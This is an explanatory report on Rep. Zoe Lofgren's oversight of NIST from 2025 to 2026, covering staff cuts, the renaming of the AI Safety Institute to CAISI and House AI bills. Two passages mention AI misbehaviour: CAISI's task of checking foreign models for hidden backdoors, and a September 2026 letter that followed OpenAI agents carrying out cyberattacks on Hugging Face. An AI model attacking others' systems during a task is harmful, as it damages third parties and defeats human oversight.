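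On March 11, Lofgren, Stevens, Emilia Sykes and April McClain Delaney wrote to Craig Burkhardt, NIST's acting head. Agencies had to send reorganization plans to the White House within two days. The four Democrats asked for NIST's plan as soon as it was submitted, and for a staff briefing within a week on how NIST had prepared it and how it would affect the workforce (House Science Committee Democrats, 2025).

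They also argued that cutting NIST until it could no longer function would violate the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which limits a president's power to withhold money that Congress has appropriated. The argument is weak if it concerns staffing alone, because the act is about money, and an agency can dismiss people and still spend its budget on other permitted work. It would be much stronger if NIST had left the money unspent.

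### The Saving NIST's Workforce Act

A week later Lofgren introduced H.R. 2209, the Saving NIST's Workforce Act, and similar bills for the Energy Department, NASA, the National Science Foundation and NOAA. Stevens co-led the NIST bill. The sponsors said in *Committee Leaders Introduce Bills to Stop Trump & Musk's Reckless Firings* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2025) that there was "no reason to believe" formal layoffs would go any better than the earlier firings.

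*Saving NIST's Workforce Act* (Lofgren, 2025) would have barred NIST from starting or carrying out any reduction in force. It would also have barred NIST from dismissing career staff against their will, except for misconduct, delinquency or inefficiency. Both prohibitions would have lasted until Congress enacted full-year funding for NIST for fiscal year 2026.

The second prohibition mattered more, because the March firings were not a reduction in force and the first would not have stopped them. The Senate version, which Mazie Hirono of Hawaii and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland introduced later that year, covered only formal layoffs (U.S. Congress, *Saving NIST's Workforce Act*). Under Lofgren's version, an administration could still have tried to use the exception for inefficiency by describing mass dismissals as a response to poor performance.

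The Republican majority on the Science Committee never took up the bill, and PolicySoup's *Saving NIST's Workforce Act* still listed it in committee in June 2026. By then the bill had no purpose, because Congress had passed the full-year funding law in January. Even if the bill had become law the day Lofgren introduced it, the freeze would have ended with that funding law, after about ten months.

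The bill probably would not have saved many jobs directly. It came too late for the 73 and did not order NIST to take them back. NIST completed no formal layoffs in 2025, and most of the people who left did so in ways that the bill did not restrict. The best argument for the bill is that a guarantee against layoffs might have persuaded some employees to stay in spring 2025, when they were waiting for a layoff plan and NIST was offering them money to leave.

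### The April letter and the missing replies

Lofgren's fourth letter, on April 2, had 22 signers, all Democrats. She led it with McClain Delaney of Maryland and Joe Neguse of Colorado, the two states where NIST has campuses. They called on Lutnick to reinstate everyone the department had dismissed and to answer four questions by April 16, according to Office of Rep. April McClain Delaney's *Reps. McClain Delaney; SST Ranking Member Lofgren; and Neguse Lead 19 Colleagues* (2025). They asked how layoffs would affect each part of NIST, how it would keep its scientists, what would happen to its role in international standards, including those for AI, and what the cuts would mean for competition in AI, quantum science and semiconductors.

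The signers cited reports that NIST planned to eliminate its whole Atomic Spectroscopy Group, which runs a database that receives 70,000 queries a month. The letter does not mention the AI Safety Institute, and neither do those of February 18 and March 11, although Lofgren had supported extra money for it a year earlier. She defended NIST as a whole and included AI in a list of technologies.

In October 2026, Lofgren wrote to Lutnick that the department had not "formally replied to any of my oversight requests in nearly two years" and had not produced a single document in response, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). At a Senate committee hearing on the 2026 budget, a senator similarly told Lutnick that his department had ignored virtually all inquiries from the committee's Democrats, according to Rev's *Lutnick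 Testifies on Budget Request*.

### From AISI to CAISI

On June 3, 2025, Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Five days earlier, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had described a draft announcement that kept "safety" in the name and gave the center largely the same responsibilities.

In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. This describes the institute poorly, because companies took part in its work voluntarily and it had no power to regulate or censor anybody.

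Much of that work continued. CAISI stayed inside NIST, and its tasks still included testing models, writing guidelines and making voluntary agreements with developers. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its main role as "more or less the same".

Lutnick told the renamed institute, CAISI, to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also assess foreign AI systems for hidden backdoors and covert influence, and represent the United States against other governments' "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had described a different emphasis in 2024: reducing the risks of models and using watermarks to identify AI-generated content.

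Observers disagreed about how much the renaming mattered. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the same core mission under a new name and a sign of bipartisan support. Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and global competition. The list of tasks mostly supports MacKenzie on testing, but Carvao has the better argument about purpose, since lobbying against foreign rules is an odd task for an agency that other countries trust for neutral measurement.

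Lofgren does not appear to have commented publicly on the renaming. The new mission only partly matched her earlier positions. She had asked for AI safety work to rest on evidence, and the phrase "demonstrable risks" sounds similar. But she had also criticized SB 1047 for neglecting misinformation and discrimination, and neither is among the risks Lutnick listed. In June 2026, when her committee took up a bill on the center, she called it "a bipartisan initiative" to measure the risks of advanced AI (Lofgren, 2026, *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup*).

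Chris Fall became the center's director in April 2026 and stepped down about three months later, the second leadership change in three months, according to MeriTalk. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. It is unclear whether Lofgren raised the departures with the department.

### Oversight after the cuts

From late 2025, Lofgren's letters to Commerce were more often about money and conflicts of interest than about staff. In their December letter about the semiconductor institute SMART USA, she and Stevens warned that NIST's "arbitrary and capricious decisions" to end funding would make future partners reluctant to trust the agency, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Members Lofgren and Stevens Demand Answers on Terminated SMART USA Institute* (2025). In February 2026 she called on Lutnick to resign over his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey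 Epstein.

A month later she questioned a deal that NIST's CHIPS program had announced for a government stake in the mining company USA Rare Earth. Lofgren (2026) wrote that, according to the company's disclosure, the department would keep all its shares even if it withdrew its entire investment, and she called such terms "deeply strange".

Her October 2026 letter gave Lutnick until November 6, just after the midterm elections, to answer the outstanding requests. On November 12, with the Democrats about to take the House, she sent notices to more than 30 companies, people and federal agencies telling them to preserve their records. According to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Notifies Agencies, Companies, and Individuals Tied to Committee Oversight* (2026), the recipients included USA Rare Earth and agencies under the committee's jurisdiction. NIST is under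 that jurisdiction, but this does not confirm that NIST or the Commerce Department received a notice.

The notices created no new duty for agencies, because the Federal Records Act already requires them to keep such records. But an official who deletes something now will find it harder to plead ignorance if the committee later issues a subpoena. Bobby Scott, the senior Democrat on the Education and Workforce Committee, had sent the head of AmeriCorps a similar reminder on November 4.

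On December 2 she asked the Commerce Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, to investigate what she described as the administration's conflicts of interest with the chipmaker Nvidia, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Commerce IG to Investigate Trump Administration Conflicts* (2026). This route does not depend on Lutnick's cooperation.

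## Bills on NIST's AI work and rules for AI developers

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could rename the AI Safety Institute with a press statement because no law had created it. The Science Committee has approved two bills to give the institute a legal basis, one in September 2024 and one in June 2026, and Lofgren backed both. The first died when that Congress ended, and the full House had not yet voted on the second as of mid-September 2026.

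### The September 2024 markup

On September 11, 2024, the committee approved nine AI bills in about an hour and a half, all by voice vote. Hendrix (2024) published a transcript in *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. One of the nine, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497) by Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, would have replaced the institute with a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability at NIST. The center would have studied the safety and reliability of advanced models and developed voluntary tests and standards for companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google endorsed the bill, according to House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024).

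Lofgren was a cosponsor. She told the committee that the science behind AI safety was "in its infancy" and that the country lacked the standards, benchmarks and evaluations to understand the risks. Five weeks earlier she had made the same point to Scott Wiener as a reason to set SB 1047 aside. The two positions are consistent, since reliable tests have to exist before a law can depend on them. But they also meant that any binding rules would have to wait for NIST, which had little money for the work.

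Lofgren came close to saying this herself when the committee took up a bill on voluntary guidance for developers. She called it "unfortunate" that some state legislators were "rushing ahead", and said that regulation might be needed at some point and that NIST's expertise would have to inform it.

Lofgren thought the new name in H.R. 9497 was unnecessary and could cause confusion at home and abroad. She also said that the bill, which authorized $10 million a year, "significantly underfunds" the work it gave NIST.

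Haley Stevens offered an amendment to remove the $10 million limit. She said that the United Kingdom had put more than $100 million into its institute and that Canada had pledged $50 million. Lofgren added that the British were spending ten times what the bill would authorize. Neither said how many years the British money covered, so the yearly gap may have been smaller. Frank Lucas, then the chairman, replied that removing the limit would be "a blank check" and that $10 million was double what NIST had spent that fiscal year on all its AI work. That comparison does not show that $10 million was enough. Congress had cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10% that year, according to a letter to Senate appropriators from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) and other groups, and an agency short of money will spend little on new work even when that work is badly needed. Stevens withdrew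 the amendment rather than disrupt the committee's agenda.

H.R. 9497 got no further than the committee and expired, as unpassed bills do, when the two-year Congress ended in January 2025. Nobody at the markup spoke against it, so it probably failed for lack of time. The committee approved it less than eight weeks before a presidential election, and the majority's leaders, who decide what reaches the House floor, had other priorities.

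### The ten bills of June 2026

On June 25, 2026, the committee, now chaired by Texas Republican Brian Babin, approved ten more AI bills, several of them new versions of the 2024 bills.

| Bill | Main agency | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | NIST | Establish CAISI in law |
| AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act (H.R. 9341) | NIST | Produce voluntary guidelines that make federal data easier to use for training AI |
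| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9333) | NIST | Set up a voluntary program to track flaws in AI systems |
| READ AI Models Act (H.R. 6461) | NIST | Pilot voluntary resources for documenting AI models |
| Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act (H.R. 8893) | NIST | Support standards for determining where digital content came from |
| Data Infrastructure Energy Measurement and Standards Act (H.R. 9372) | NIST and the Energy Department | Improve how data centers measure energy and water use |
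| Workforce for AI Trust Act (H.R. 9334) | National Science Foundation (NSF) and NIST | Train people to build trustworthy AI |
| CREATE AI Act (H.R. 2385) | NSF | Give researchers and students lasting access to computing power and data |
| NSF AI Education Act (H.R. 5351) | NSF | Expand AI education and job training |
| LIFT AI Act (H.R. 5584) | NSF | Support AI literacy in schools |

Most of the votes were unanimous, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). One Republican opposed the school literacy bill, and another opposed the data center bill. The ten bills mostly fund research, training and voluntary standards, and none would set safety requirements for the companies that build advanced models.

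### Writing CAISI into law

Obernolte introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act on June 18. His original cosponsors were Valerie Foushee, Babin and two other Republicans, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). Lofgren was not among them, though she had cosponsored the 2024 bill. In her opening statement at the markup, she called the new bill "critical legislation", and the committee approved it 29 to 0.

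The bill would rename the center the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which keeps the initials CAISI. A substitute text from House Science Committee Republicans (2026) would require the center to be established within 60 days of the bill becoming law. The center would study powerful AI systems, help write voluntary standards and track risks from foreign AI. Its tests would be voluntary for companies, and it would have no power to regulate them, according to Modern Action, a website that summarizes bills.

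The official statement of purpose no longer mentions safety. The 2024 bill, H.R. 9497, was for evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems, while H.R. 9363 is for evaluating AI systems. Lofgren objected when the 2024 bill dropped "Safety Institute" from the center's name. In her 2026 statement, she used the new name without complaint and described the center's job as measuring the risks of advanced AI, so she seems to have decided that the work mattered more than the name.

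If a law established CAISI, a commerce secretary could no longer abolish it by announcement, as Lutnick could have done in 2025. But the secretary could still leave jobs unfilled, and Congress could still decline to fund it. According to PRIA, another bill-summary site, the section creating the center would expire five years after enactment, although the bill authorizes money for six fiscal years. If the bill became law in December 2026, the center's legal basis would end in December 2031, about three months into the last year of authorized funding.

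### How much money

In March 2024, NIST requested an extra $47.7 million for all its AI work, including the institute. Congress instead kept the institute's limit at $10 million a year and again allowed CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026.

H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032. That is twice the 2026 limit, but only about 42% of the increase NIST had wanted for its wider AI program two years earlier. At the markup, Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He had already proposed that annual amount for three years in the draft Great American AI Act, according to FedScoop.

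Obernolte then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed and that the sponsors would have a better idea when the bill was ready for the House floor. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. Babin said in his opening statement, published by House Science Committee Republicans, that funding should "perhaps be higher than the proposed amendments", but that the committee should not endanger the bill's progress.

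The $100 million would have been only an authorization, so appropriators could still have funded CAISI at $10 million. NIST can spend even less, because current law says "up to" $10 million. A higher authorization would still help the center's supporters, who could cite it when asking appropriators for money.

Lofgren's clearest public comments on the amount came at the 2024 markup, where she called $10 million a year too little but did not propose a figure of her own. Neither her opening statement at the 2026 markup nor her press release afterward mentioned an amount. The members Roll Call quoted asking for more money that day were Obernolte and Babin, both Republicans.

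### The blocked amendments

In *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2026), Lofgren also complained that Republicans had voted down several Democratic priorities at the markup and barred others from consideration by threatening to drop the bills. She said these priorities concerned data centers, community colleges and young people's exposure to AI.

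Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said she had planned an amendment to help NIST understand how data centers' energy and water use affects nearby communities. According to Rivas, Republicans "threatened to pull the bill" if she went ahead, though she did not know whether Babin or his staff had made that decision. She did not offer the amendment. Babin replied that he encouraged "robust debate" but that members should not assume the committee would automatically consider or adopt an amendment.

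That answer does not address Rivas's complaint. She said the majority had told her not to offer her amendment, and Babin did not deny this in the remarks that Roll Call quotes. She had not asked for a guarantee that the amendment would pass. The threat was effective because a chairman can remove a bill from the agenda, and this bill was by a Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. If Rivas had offered the amendment, her party might have lost the bill she was trying to improve.

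The 2024 transcript partly supports Lofgren's description of a decline in good faith. Democrats offered all ten amendments at that markup. The committee adopted nine, and Stevens withdrew the other.

### Lofgren's own bills

Lofgren first introduced the Workforce for AI Trust Act in 2024, with Lucas as a cosponsor, and he joined her again in 2026. When she presented the first version, she gave the example of an engineer who fails to notice bias in the data used to train a system, so people find out only after the system has harmed someone. She proposed training more people who can catch such problems.

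The 2024 version would have had the NSF create fellowships to bring social scientists and humanities scholars into AI research, and support workshops and new courses. NIST would have developed guidance on careers, training and professional certification in managing AI risks, but the bill would not have required companies to hire certified staff. Lofgren said the country would need these experts even more once it had "developed the standards and regulations needed to govern AI systems".

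Lofgren introduced the Voluntary Consumer AI Disclosure Pilot Act on June 24, 2026, the day before the markup. The bill concerns when a business should tell people that they are dealing with an AI system instead of a person. NIST would run a pilot program with experts from universities, civil society, industry and federal agencies to work out where such notices are useful, what they should contain and how often users should see them, according to her office's *Lofgren Introduces Legislation Aimed at Improving AI Labeling Practices* (2026).

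Companies would not have to adopt the notices. Lofgren argued against uniform labels "that individuals ignore or misunderstand", a sensible worry because people soon stop noticing a warning that appears everywhere. But a company that profits from letting customers think they are talking to a person has the least reason to join a voluntary scheme. The pilot could still produce tested wording for a later law to require.

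Babin wrote and Lofgren cosponsored the AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act, which would have NIST develop voluntary guidelines for making federal data more accessible for training AI models. Babin said the bill carries out a recommendation in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan to make scientific data ready for AI. The bill would put no duties on AI companies.

In June, the committee approved ten bills, including the Workforce and data bills but not the disclosure bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by September 17. The American Institute of Physics tracker *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists the June committee vote as the latest action on the CAISI bill.

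### The FRONTIER Act

Lori Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. They took it from their broader Great American AI Act draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Unlike Lofgren's bills, it would put legal duties on developers of the most powerful AI systems. They would have to disclose risks, submit to independent safety reviews and report dangerous incidents to the government (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

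Suppose a developer discovers that its model has helped someone break into a computer network. Under the flaw-reporting bill that Lofgren's committee approved, telling NIST about the weakness would be voluntary. The FRONTIER Act would require the developer to report the break-in if it counted as a dangerous incident under that act.

Trahan has since revised the bill. The new version would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but it would set no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The bill was not law as of December 4.

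Lofgren does not appear to have taken a public position on the FRONTIER Act. On September 16, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the Science Committee, led a letter urging House leaders to act on AI after OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ten members signed, including Obernolte, Lieu and Foushee. Lofgren did not sign, but that isn't evidence of support or opposition. The letter asked for votes on bills that committees had already approved, and she had asked for the same in June.

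Lofgren's past arguments give her reasons both to oppose and to support the FRONTIER Act. She told Wiener in 2024 that nobody had reliable tests for dangerous capabilities, and outside reviewers would need such tests to judge a model under the act. But she also wanted Congress rather than California to set the rules, which this bill would do. A duty to report incidents would be easier for her to accept because it does not depend on predicting what a model can do.

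### Plans for 2027

The day after the November 2026 election, Lofgren said she would seek the committee's chair. Her first priority would be to stop what she called Trump's "politicization of science", according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee* (2026). She also said, "We need to build responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation." In 2024 she had described regulation as a later step, after NIST had done more of the groundwork. Her November statement did not specify what the rules should require or whom they should cover.

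The committee will have to divide its time between AI and other work. In October, Lofgren said that the administration had taken "a sledgehammer" to the foundations of research and that Democrats would have to put the pieces back together (Daniel, 2026, *Democrats Outline Priorities for Next Congress' House Science Committee*). Curwood and Doering (2026, *A New Top Priority for House Democrats?*) interviewed her about the committee's plans for January, which include the Environmental Protection Agency and climate science. She told FedScoop that her legislative priorities would be quantum technology, fusion energy and AI, and that AI might be the hardest to legislate on because of politicization.

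She also told FedScoop that she wanted laws to be "more prescriptive on how money is spent". For CAISI, that could mean setting a minimum amount that NIST must spend on the center instead of a maximum. Lofgren has not proposed this for CAISI, and appropriators would have to provide the money.

On December 1, the research and technology subcommittee, which Obernolte chairs, held a hearing on how AI is improving Americans' lives and advancing discovery. The witnesses were the mathematician Terence Tao and executives from Rhodium Scientific, A11yVets and the drug-design company Generate:Biomedicines, according to House Science Committee Republicans' *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026). Nobody from NIST testified. Lofgren issued an opening statement with a headline about AI's impact on "the scientific enterprise", according to Targeted News Service.

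Hendrix and Jackson (2026) noted in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats will have subpoena power in both chambers when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. As of early December, House Democrats do not appear to have formally confirmed Lofgren as chair, although FedScoop described her as "poised to lead" the committee. She has chaired the House's administration and ethics committees but never the science committee. Any of the ten bills not enacted by January 3 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.
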